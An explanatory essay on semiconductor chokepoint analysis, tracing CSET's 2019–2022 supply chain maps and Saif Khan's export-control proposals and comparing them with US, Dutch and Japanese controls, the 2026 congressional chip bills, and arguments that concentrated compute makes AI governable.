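# Semiconductor chokepoint analysis as a method for compute governance

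## What is a chip chokepoint, and how do analysts find one?

Semiconductor chokepoint analysis is a method for studying how the world makes advanced computer chips. An analyst breaks production into steps, works out which firms and countries can perform each one, and looks for inputs that only a few of them can supply. Policymakers care about the results because AI companies train and run their systems on specialised chips. The computing power these chips supply is called compute, and compute governance is the attempt to influence AI by influencing who gets it.

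Most of the published work came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, between 2019 and 2022. Its researchers wanted to know which parts of the chip supply chain China could not replace if the United States and its allies stopped selling them. They used "chokepoint" to mean an input that advanced chips need and that only the United States and its allies produce.

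A supply chain map can show that a few suppliers dominate an input. Analysts need further evidence to predict whether withholding the input would work, and to judge whether a government should withhold it, given the costs and risks.

### How an AI chip gets made

A single chip often takes more than 1,000 production steps and crosses borders 70 times or more, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), the fullest of CSET's maps. The steps fall into three stages: design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging.

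In design, engineers at a company such as Nvidia decide what the chip should do, draw its circuits, lay them out and check that they will work. A modern chip has billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, so nobody can draw one by hand, and designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP, from firms such as Arm in Britain. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead in EDA. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) reported that Synopsys held 37 percent of the market and Cadence 25 percent, followed by Mentor Graphics at 15 percent and Ansys at 13 percent. They lead partly because the top chipmakers show a new manufacturing process to the leading EDA firms while still developing it, whereas a Chinese rival may get the same information later, incomplete or without proper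 support.

Fabrication happens in a factory called a fab. A foundry is a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs. A deposition tool lays a film on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a photomask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves the photoresist wherever the pattern lets it through. An etching tool carves the pattern into the film below, cleaning tools remove the debris, and a polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer. A chip may contain dozens of layers, so the wafer goes through these steps many times, with inspections along the way.

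Lithography limits how fine the pattern can be. The industry sorts chips into generations, or nodes, named in nanometres (nm); a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. Mass production at about 5 nm and below requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. One Dutch company, ASML, sells all the EUV machines. The preceding technology, immersion DUV lithography, prints with deep ultraviolet light through water and can reach about 7 nm by repeated exposure. ASML dominates that market too. The only other supplier is Nikon, in Japan, and Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts Japan's share at 9 percent.

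Very few companies run fabs at the smallest nodes. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted the chipmakers that had or planned capacity at each node as of 2019. There were 94 at 180 nm or below, 26 at 45 nm or below, and three at 5 nm: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Cost explains most of the decline. A state-of-the-art fab costs more than $10 billion, of which chipmaking equipment can account for 80 percent, and only a company with enormous sales can earn the money back. TSMC had 54 percent of the world foundry market for logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data) in the 2021 report, with a larger share at the leading edge, and it makes most of today's leading AI processors.

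In conventional packaging, workers cut the finished wafer into separate chips, mount each one on a frame with wires, seal it in a protective case and test it. AI processors need advanced packaging, which joins the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one dense unit. The HBM sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. TSMC fabricates AI processors and also does much of their advanced packaging.

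### Where the method came from

The term "chokepoint" was in use in China before CSET existed. In 2018 the government newspaper *S&T Daily* listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that held the country back, eight of which concerned the design and manufacture of advanced chips, according to Defense One (2024). American analysts later asked which technologies the United States could use to hold China back.

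The earliest CSET statement is a letter to the US Commerce Department from the centre's director, Jason Matheny. Matheny (2019) compared AI software, AI chips and chipmaking equipment as possible targets for export controls, and favoured the equipment. By his figures, firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94 percent of it, and it was hard to copy, steal or smuggle. Saif Khan narrowed the search in CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* in December 2019, calling lithography equipment the primary "choke-point" in China's AI chip supply. Khan also tied the idea to "weaponized interdependence", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's term for a state's use of its authority over the hubs of a global network to cut off an adversary. Carrick Flynn extended Matheny's comparison in 2020 in CSET's *Recommendations on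 Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*.

Two papers from April 2020 supplied most of the remaining argument. Khan and Flynn's paper for the Brookings Institution described how few firms can make leading-edge chips and the equipment for them. CSET's *AI Chips*, by Khan and Alexander Mann, explained why leading-edge chips matter for AI. They estimated that using older AI chips makes the overall cost at least ten times higher, mainly because larger transistors use more electricity. In January 2021, Khan, Mann and Dahlia Peterson published the full map in a report, and Khan published a companion policy brief.

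### Drawing the map

The 2021 procedure begins by dividing the chain into segments and estimating how much of the industry's value each segment adds. Khan and colleagues split the industry's 2019 semiconductor sales of $444.5 billion into design ($143.0 billion), fabrication ($248.1 billion) and assembly, testing and packaging ($53.4 billion), then subtracted what firms at each stage spent on inputs. Fabs bought $66.4 billion of equipment, $10.9 billion of wafers and $19.0 billion of other materials, which leaves $151.8 billion for fabrication itself. Because they lacked country data for the other materials, they added the $19.0 billion back to fabrication in the final table, and did the same with packaging materials.

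Next they estimated each country's share of each segment. Multiplying each segment's share of value by the country's share of that segment, then adding the results, gives the country's share of the whole industry. For China, the calculation is as follows.

| Segment | Share of total value | China's share of segment | China's contribution (percentage points) | US share of segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
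| EDA software | 1.5% | under 1% | 0.01 | 96% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02 | 52% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 4% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Fab equipment | 14.9% | 1% | 0.15 | 44% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging equipment | 2.4% | 9% | 0.22 | 23% |
| Design | 29.8% | 5% | 1.49 | 47% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 7% | 2.69 | 33% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 14% | 1.34 | 28% |
| Total | 100% | | about 6.0 | 39% |

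The three production stages accounted for more than nine tenths of China's 6 percent. The inputs to those stages, where the analysts found most of the chokepoints, accounted for almost none of it.

The value figures are a poor guide to leverage, though, because leverage depends on what buyers would lose without an input and how long they would need to replace it, rather than on what they pay for it. American EDA firms held 96 percent of a segment worth 1.5 percent of the total, or about 1.4 points of world value. China earned almost as much, 1.3 points, from assembly, testing and packaging. Yet a customer who loses a Chinese packaging house can turn to large competitors in Taiwan or the United States, whereas a Chinese chip designer who loses Synopsys and Cadence has no comparable alternative. Khan and colleagues knew of one Chinese firm, Empyrean, that could reportedly take a design from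 start to finish, and only for certain analog and mixed-signal chips. EUV lithography is an even stronger example. ASML's EUV sales in 2019 were $3.1 billion, or 0.7 percent of the value of the chips sold that year, but nobody can mass-produce 5 nm chips without the machines.

In a further step, which does not use value, the analysts rated the capability of the United States and China in dozens of narrower items as high, moderate, low, or minimal to none. They marked an item as a chokepoint if China rated low or worse and only the United States and its allies made the versions that advanced chips require. The resulting list included EDA software, core IP, the best photoresists, leading-edge logic fabs and many types of chipmaking equipment, with EUV and immersion DUV lithography at the top.

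Whether analysts find a chokepoint can depend on how finely they divide the supply chain. China was competitive in etching tools as a group, and TSMC was using machines from the Chinese firm AMEC at its 7 nm and 5 nm nodes. But AMEC's tools could not cut the finest features, and China had no atomic layer etching tools, which remove material with the most precision. Khan and colleagues therefore classified atomic layer etching tools as a chokepoint, but not other etching tools.

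Concentration alone was not enough for them either. They dismissed as a chokepoint the laser systems that mark wafers with identifiers, a market of about $500,000 a year. Only American firms made these systems, but China and others could readily develop such simple machines.

### How far to trust the map

The numbers date from about 2019, and some are estimates. Companies like Intel that both design and fabricate their chips do not publish a price for fabrication. Khan and colleagues assumed that these companies spend the same fraction of their sales on fabrication as companies that hire a foundry, and counted the rest as the value of design. The 6 percent for China is best read as a rough estimate.

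Assigning firms to countries causes more trouble. The report assigned each firm's entire market share to the country of its headquarters, but for a multinational company, which country that is can be a matter of choice. The 96 percent US share of EDA evidently includes Mentor Graphics, which the German company Siemens owns. Moving Mentor's 15 percent to Germany would leave the United States with about 81 percent. In integrated assembly tools, the report counted ASM Pacific of Hong Kong as Chinese and so gave China 97.6 percent of the market. Lin, using the later public version of the data, attributed 98 percent of the same market to Singapore.

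A chip company's headquarters is also a poor guide to where its factories are. American firms owned about 21 percent of world fab capacity in Khan and Flynn's data, but Khan put the share located in the United States at only about 10 percent. Foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of the capacity in China. Ownership and location both matter for export controls, because a government can give orders to a company under its jurisdiction and can also lose access to a plant in another country.

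The capability ratings are the most subjective part of the analysis. Khan and colleagues based them on their own reading of company claims, sales figures and technical reports, without a formula for turning that evidence into a grade. For example, they rated China's capability in polishing tools as moderate and wrote that the tools were not a critical chokepoint except at the leading edge. In the companion brief of the same month, Khan listed the tools as a chokepoint without limiting this to the leading edge. The disagreement is small and would not arise over EUV lithography, but it suggests that the lower half of the list depends a good deal on who is grading.

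### The chokepoints that came later

Khan's 2021 list of chokepoints includes neither HBM nor advanced packaging, although Khan named advanced packaging among the "critical chokepoints" where the United States and its allies led in the same brief's passage on research funding. In mapping the supply chain, however, Khan and colleagues described assembly, testing and packaging as the part with the lowest barriers to entry, and as one of China's strengths; Chinese firms held 21 percent of the market for outsourced work. They also expected memory design to stop being a major chokepoint, because memory chips were closer to a commodity and Chinese firms were good at competing on price.

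Those judgements were fair for the categories as defined, but the categories were too broad. One grouped wiring an ordinary chip to a metal frame with joining a processor to its memory at very fine scale, and another grouped HBM with the working memory in every laptop.

The 2021 report also gave the technical reason this would matter. For years, the density of transistors in processors and memory chips had grown much faster than the density of the connections between the two, so communication between chips was becoming the bottleneck. AI work makes this worse because an AI processor performs a huge number of calculations at once and sits idle when data arrive late. HBM and advanced packaging are designed to shorten and widen the data path by stacking memory chips and placing them right next to the processor.

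Demand for HBM and advanced packaging then rose sharply. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40 percent of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27 percent from better chips and 33 percent from longer training runs. More chips and better chips both require more HBM and advanced packaging. Only a handful of companies, nearly all in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, had the skill and production lines to supply them, and those companies could not expand quickly. By then both inputs fitted CSET's definition of a chokepoint much better than they had in 2019. In December 2024 the US government put HBM under export control.

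### Keeping the map current

A static report cannot follow changes like these. *ETO Supply Chain Explorer* (Arnold, VerWey et al., 2022) turns CSET's data into a public, interactive map of the chain, released through CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Users can click on a stage or an input to see what it does and who supplies it, or highlight everything a chosen country or company provides. The underlying dataset is free to download.

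The Explorer's first version drew on the 2021 report. A July 2025 update replaced 2019 figures with 2024 figures in most entries, added market shares for individual companies and revised the list of inputs, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Most of the new data come from TechInsights, a commercial research firm. The Explorer still assigns market shares by headquarters, and now specifies that this means the headquarters of a company's ultimate parent.

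Its test for concentration is simpler than the 2021 definition of a chokepoint. An input gets the darkest shade if firms from a single country hold more than 75 percent of the market, and a medium shade if it takes two or three countries to reach 75 percent. By the figures Lin cited, EDA software would get the darkest shade, with the United States at 96 percent, and advanced photomasks would get the medium shade, with Japan at 53 percent and the United States at 40. The rule leaves out whether the dominant country is an American ally and how hard the input would be to replace. Integrated assembly tools, a $34 million market in 2019, get the same shade as EUV lithography.

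The Explorer still uses figures from 2019 or 2022 for a few inputs, and it keeps no history of its data. To see whether a chokepoint has weakened, an analyst has to check that the Explorer and the 2021 report assign companies to the same countries, then compare the Explorer's current shares with the report's tables.

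## How does the analysis select export controls, and how far has US policy followed it?

A government that knows the chokepoints still has to choose which inputs to withhold, from whom, and at what level of technology. Khan's 2021 policy brief offered a procedure for choosing. It aimed to keep China importing advanced chips, so that the countries selling them could refuse particular buyers, such as the Chinese military, while still supplying ordinary companies.

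China's spending made export controls on chipmaking equipment and materials look feasible. The government was giving its chip industry about $15 billion a year. By Khan's figures, 65 percent of the early subsidies went to fabs, 17 percent to chip designers, and only 8 percent to equipment and materials. The new fabs would therefore depend on foreign equipment and materials, and foreign governments could block those exports.

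### The order of the controls

Under Khan's procedure, the United States and its allies first try to slow the construction of advanced fabs in China. They withhold chipmaking equipment and, if they want to go further, photomasks, photoresists and support from EDA companies. EDA companies need a fab's "process design kit", a description of its manufacturing process, to write software for that fab. If American EDA companies stopped accepting kits from advanced Chinese fabs, designers would have no software for preparing chip designs for those fabs.

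If governments could not agree on these controls, or the controls failed, Khan's fallback was to slow China's chip designers by denying them EDA software and licensed chip designs. Khan ranked this lower because designers can pirate software, especially copies already installed on their own computers, and because American EDA firms would lose sales.

Controls on finished chips come last, since they give leverage only while China has to import chips. If China still lacked advanced fabs, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could control chips as they left the factory. If China had the fabs but not the designers, exporting countries would also have to withhold chip designs, because Chinese fabs could otherwise make the chips. Khan also wanted cloud companies to vet their largest customers, because a Chinese organisation could set up a shell company in the United States and rent the chips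 it could not import.

Khan argued that officials should start from a presumption of refusal when the buyer is a Chinese fab. In practice they had approved most licences, and fewer machines needed one than before. According to Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020), US exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. Khan also argued that governments should control an item only if China cannot make it and every producing country joins in. Controls that a small group of supplier countries applies together are called plurilateral controls. Khan expected the existing export control body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, to be too slow because it has 42 members, including Russia, and proposed a new forum of the main chip-producing countries.

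### Who has to agree

For each chokepoint, Khan listed a "minimum viable group" of partners, the smallest set of countries that could make a control work by refusing to sell. Some of these groups are listed below.

| Chokepoint | Minimum viable group |
|---|---|
| EDA software | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV lithography machines | Netherlands, Japan |
| Atomic layer etching tools | United States, Japan, United Kingdom |
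| Advanced ion implanters | United States, Japan, Taiwan |
| Photoresists for EUV and immersion DUV | Japan, United States, South Korea |
| Leading-edge photomasks | Japan, United States, Taiwan, South Korea |

The groups are based only on what each country produces, so their members might not agree to a control. Khan regarded these groups as the bare minimum and preferred that all the producing countries take part.

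The United States is not among the countries that supply lithography machines, Khan's most important chokepoint. Yet lithography suits export control better than any other chokepoint. Each type of machine serves a known range of nodes, so a government can choose a node and control the machines needed to reach it. A fab that cannot get the right lithography machine also has no reason to buy the other tools for the same production line. Withholding EUV machines limits China to about 7 nm. Denying it immersion DUV machines as well would stop it from building new fabs at 28 nm and below, because no other machines can mass-produce chips at those nodes.

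This approach depends on Dutch cooperation. If the Dutch refused, Khan's alternative was for the United States, Japan and a few other countries to control equipment such as atomic layer etching tools, ion implanters and inspection tools. Many of these machines work at both old and new nodes, so officials would have to judge each sale by the fab it was going to. China also had a better chance of making these machines itself.

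Khan's broadest option was to control lithography and the other equipment together. American toolmakers would then lose sales as well, which might help persuade the Dutch and the Japanese. China would also have to replace many kinds of machine at once, instead of spending all its subsidies on lithography.

An episode from 2018 suggests that American tools give the US government some influence over lithography. The Commerce Department put the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, over the alleged theft of trade secrets from Micron. Khan recounted in the 2020 brief that staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left Fujian Jinhua's $6 billion plant the same day. Engineers from two other American firms and from the Dutch lithography company ASML soon followed. Khan thought ASML might have obeyed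 an American ban because its machines were of little use without American tools. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. But the plant was still bringing its equipment online, so the case is weaker evidence of how a ban would affect an established fab with trained staff and spare parts.

### How strict a cut-off?

Khan compared four possible cut-offs. Each covers the stated node and everything more advanced, so 45 nm is the strictest.

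| Cut-off | Equipment that the cut-off targets | Cost of chips outside the cut-off, relative to 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment purchases affected (2021 projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Immersion DUV, used by most fabs | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | Immersion DUV, now essential | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
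| 5 nm | EUV | under 2 times | $0 |

The cost column shows how far behind China would be if it had to rely on the chips it could still make in new fabs. A control at 5 nm would do China little harm because the chips just outside it cost less than twice as much, whereas a control at 45 nm would raise the cost 25-fold.

A stricter cut-off is harder to sustain because it costs the toolmakers more and gives China more reason to replace them. Khan projected that China would spend $13.2 billion on fab equipment in 2021. A 16 nm cut-off would affect about 8 percent of that, and a 28 nm cut-off about 57 percent. Tightening the cut-off from 16 to 28 nm raises the penalty from 5-fold to 13-fold but puts another $6.4 billion of annual sales at risk. Chinese toolmakers would gain those customers. They were already developing machines for the older nodes but had no comprehensive effort under way at 16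 nm. China also had a good deal of capacity at 45 nm and below, and a ban on new machines would not shut it down.

Khan called 45 nm the boldest choice, judged 28 or 16 nm more sustainable, and kept 5 nm as a fallback in case China made good progress on everything except EUV. The multiples compare old chips with the best available in 2021. If China stays behind a fixed cut-off, the penalty should grow as leading fabs move beyond 5 nm.

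To win over companies and allies, Khan proposed research funding equal to the gross margin (sales minus the direct cost of the goods) that toolmakers would lose. Khan expected the losses to be short-lived because the world would need about as many chips as before, so other countries would build the fabs that China did not and buy the same tools.

### What governments did

Some of the policy came before the advice. In 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. Khan later advised the Netherlands to keep blocking those exports and to restrict immersion DUV machines as well.

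Meanwhile, the United States was finding ways to control goods it did not make. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, and Synopsys stopped sending it software updates. But Huawei designed many of its own chips, and the listing did not stop TSMC from making them in Taiwan.

The department closed this gap in 2020 by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The earlier version applied only if the American technology was tightly controlled. The new version, aimed at Huawei, required a licence for chips from any fab that used American equipment or software, even if the fab's tools needed no licence for China. TSMC complied because no advanced fab could operate without American tools.

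Khan accepted that the Huawei rule had worked but advised governments to use such rules sparingly, because they are difficult to enforce and impose American policy on allies. Khan preferred joint controls by the countries with advanced fabs, and saw the foreign direct product rule partly as a bargaining tool for securing those controls.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of AI chips above set performance levels and of equipment for advanced fabs. A year later it widened the chip controls to cover processors that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first limits. During 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced licence requirements for advanced chipmaking equipment, including some immersion DUV machines. In December 2024 the department added controls on HBM. South Korean companies make most HBM, so this control also relies on the foreign direct product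 rule.

These equipment controls are close to what Khan proposed. They cover the machines at the top of the chokepoint list, and by 2023 both countries in the minimum viable group for immersion DUV had adopted some. However, Khan wanted all the producing countries to act together or not at all, whereas the United States acted first, in 2022, and its partners followed.

The US went much further than Khan advised on finished chips, setting a performance limit that applies to harmless buyers as well as military laboratories. Khan wanted exporters to refuse sales to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human rights violators and companies working with the military, and to sell freely to everyone else. For AI chips, Khan suggested that governments first require sellers to report who was buying and how many, then restrict buyers found to be using the chips dangerously.

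Khan's reasons were partly commercial. Chinese companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, many times what the Chinese government spent on subsidies, and those sales helped fund the American lead. A chip company that loses a Chinese customer may not find another, whereas a toolmaker can sell to the fabs that are built elsewhere instead of in China.

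Sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor, are a partial move back. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 Washington was allowing the H200 into China case by case. This is looser than a ban, but Khan had warned that case-by-case licensing can do nearly as much commercial harm as refusal, because customers who fear delays look for other suppliers. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

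The similarities between CSET's proposals and these measures do not show that the proposals led to the measures. The Dutch licence decision and the Huawei rule both preceded the 2021 brief, so the brief cannot have prompted them. Officials working on the later rules could have looked at the same few suppliers and reached similar conclusions independently.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would write stricter controls into law. Their supporters spent the second half of 2026 attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate version in July, as WBIW reported in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three.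 Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. As of December 4 none of the bills was yet law, and congressional leaders expected to release the combined defence package within days.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, a gap that Khan had wanted to close. In other respects, it is the furthest of the three from Khan's advice because it would bar all buyers, including civilian ones.

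The Chip Security Act is much closer. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to make exporters of advanced AI chips either track where the chips are or monitor their inventory. Khan's reporting requirement had a similar purpose, but it would have relied on sellers to report where the chips went, with no device or inspection to confirm their reports.

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their rules with American ones. If they did not, the United States could apply its own controls to their companies' products, including immersion DUV machines, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). An earlier draft banned servicing outright, but negotiators softened this to require ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted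 machines in China.

Servicing matters because a fab needs repairs and spare parts for years after it buys a machine. Khan had suggested a more speculative benefit of controls, that China might fail to maintain its imported equipment and so lose advanced capacity it already had. The MATCH Act therefore pursues Khan's aims in lithography more fully than any earlier measure, but it uses a method that Khan wanted to keep for exceptional cases.

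The sponsors argue that the current rules can be evaded. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Scott's committee on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said Nvidia itself had obeyed the law. Senators from both parties also worried about intermediaries in Southeast Asia and about remote access. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills. She wants the United States to withhold both chips and chipmaking equipment, and to tag every chip it exports. Banks has some reason to want the rules in statute, because in 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

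Smuggling is a stronger argument for tracking chips than for the MATCH Act. The case for the Act rests on the minimum viable group, the smallest set of countries that must apply a control together for it to work. If Dutch and Japanese companies can make sales or repairs that American rules would forbid, China can keep its fabs running, and American toolmakers give up sales for little benefit.

The Dutch government accepts that export controls have a place but insists on setting its own. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The Netherlands also has a financial stake, since the bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026). China's share of ASML's revenue was 15 percent in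 Khan's data and will be about 20 percent in 2026, so the company has more to lose now than when Khan proposed the controls. ASML also says a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, as Xinhua reported in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf make key parts for ASML's machines. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. He also said that European controls were effective and that nothing was leaking through them. However, the MATCH Act is aimed mainly at machines that ASML can still sell and service legally, rather than at smuggling.

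## Why might control of the chip supply make AI governable?

Governments restrict chips and chipmaking equipment partly in the hope of influencing AI itself. The argument behind that hope has four premises:

1. Developing advanced AI takes a very large amount of compute.
2. Only advanced chips can supply that much compute at a bearable cost.
3. Few companies, in few countries, can make those chips or the equipment and software behind them.
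4. Those companies, or the governments with authority over them, can find out who receives the chips and can refuse to supply them.

If all four hold, the supplier countries can see who is in a position to build advanced AI, and can limit who does.

Chokepoint analysis provides evidence for the third premise, and CSET's cost estimates for older AI chips support the second. Chokepoint analysts have mostly assumed the first, which is a claim about AI that no supply chain map could establish. The fourth premise is only partly about concentration, because a monopolist can refuse to sell to a customer but may not know where its product is after three resales. Someone could also accept the whole argument and still think that governments would use the power badly.

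### Khan's monitoring proposal

In an early version of this argument, Khan proposed requiring sellers to report their AI chip sales, and then restricting only dangerous users. The reports would cover direct exports to a country of concern, re-exports to it, and transfers within it. Khan counted developers as dangerous if they worked on military applications, or if they handled AI so unsafely or unethically that competitors might cut corners to keep up.

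Khan thought the United States could run this scheme alone, through the foreign direct product rule, or work with Taiwan and South Korea to monitor exports from the fabs. Controls on chip designs would be weaker because a Chinese company could design its own chip and order it from TSMC, even though American companies designed all the server-grade graphics processors (GPUs) and most of the specialised AI training chips.

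Sales reports show how much compute a buyer could use but not what the buyer is training, so governments would need some other way to learn that a developer was being reckless. The reports would also cover only countries of concern, leaving out American developers.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader argument that applies to developers everywhere. It compares compute with the other things an AI developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and concludes that compute is the easiest for governments to regulate, for four reasons.

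Compute is detectable at large scale, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated.

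Chokepoint analysis covers only one of the features that might make AI governable, the concentration of the chip supply. Data centres would still be large and use a lot of power if ten companies made EUV machines, though the chips going into them would be harder to track.

Sastry and colleagues argued that these properties could give governments three capacities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. For visibility, cloud companies could report their largest customers, or countries could keep an international registry of AI chips. Allocation means steering compute towards useful projects or changing the overall pace of AI progress. For enforcement, a chip might communicate at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that nobody could join thousands of them into a training cluster, or it might require a digital licence that a regulator renews.

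They offered many of these as sketches and disagreed about which were desirable. Hackers could hijack a remote off switch, and reports to a regulator could leak trade secrets. Central control of compute would itself concentrate power. But the rules could leave most computing unregulated, since by their estimate fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

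### Denying a rival or governing everyone

A government might use the chip supply to deny compute to a rival, or to hold every large developer, including domestic ones, to common rules. Denial requires the supplier countries to refuse sales, but it doesn't require the rival's consent.

The United States, at least, hardly needs the supplier countries' help to govern AI developers at home. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from such companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Congress could require reports from all of these companies without the agreement of the Netherlands or Taiwan.

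Chokepoints matter more for developers abroad. To apply common rules to these developers, the supplier countries would have to share sales records, perhaps agree on controls built into the chips, and keep selling, because they cannot attach conditions to chips that a country no longer buys.

Denying a country chips can therefore undermine common rules. Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting China off from AI chips would strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would make AI harder to govern through compute. There are some signs of this. Official Nvidia exports to China paused after Washington tightened its rules on the company's H20 chip in April 2025, and Huawei became China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed. When the United States lifted the H20 restriction that July, China imposed its own restrictions on importing the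 chip, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts.

Khan's plan would have avoided part of this conflict, because China would have kept importing chips and sellers would have reported who bought them. Restricting chips as well as machines gives up some of that information about buyers.

Denial could also help cooperation, if the United States offered to relax it. Khan suggested trading looser export controls for cuts in China's chip subsidies, and a government could make a similar offer in return for AI safety rules. The two countries may have something to discuss, since *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that both have voiced concern about AI's risks while racing to build more powerful models. But China would have to believe that the controls would be relaxed, and it would have to admit inspectors or accept monitored chips. After years under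 a chip ban, China may well suspect that the monitoring is meant to find new targets for the ban.

### Compute shares and the gap between models

If compute matters as much as the first premise implies, a country with little of it should fall behind. China has much less than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. Measured by who owns the chips instead of where they are, Chinese companies' share was just over 5 percent at the end of 2025 and had been falling.

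The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate is uncertain partly because Epoch AI could only place the share of diverted chips that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 percent.

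This is a problem for the fourth premise, because if governments could trace AI chips reliably, analysts' estimates would not span so wide a range. Yet even 1.6 million is only about a third of the compute that Google owns. Smuggling can equip an individual laboratory, but it has not come close to removing the national gap in compute.

Chinese companies also rent compute in data centres abroad, which US export controls generally allowed as of April 2026. Chinese developers can therefore use more compute than they own, and the ownership figure leaves this out too. Renting undermines a policy of denying China compute, but it is easier to monitor than chip sales because the cloud company keeps the hardware and can measure how much a customer uses. The company can also cut the customer off.

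The two countries' models are closer in capability than their shares of compute might suggest. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

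By July the gap looked even narrower. The evaluation company Arena ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 among text models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before. But a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

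Some Chinese developers have worked with very small budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Compute probably helps explain why American companies lead, but this large advantage has given them a lead of only months.

### How long does a compute advantage last?

The lead is short partly because algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute, keeps improving. Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability.

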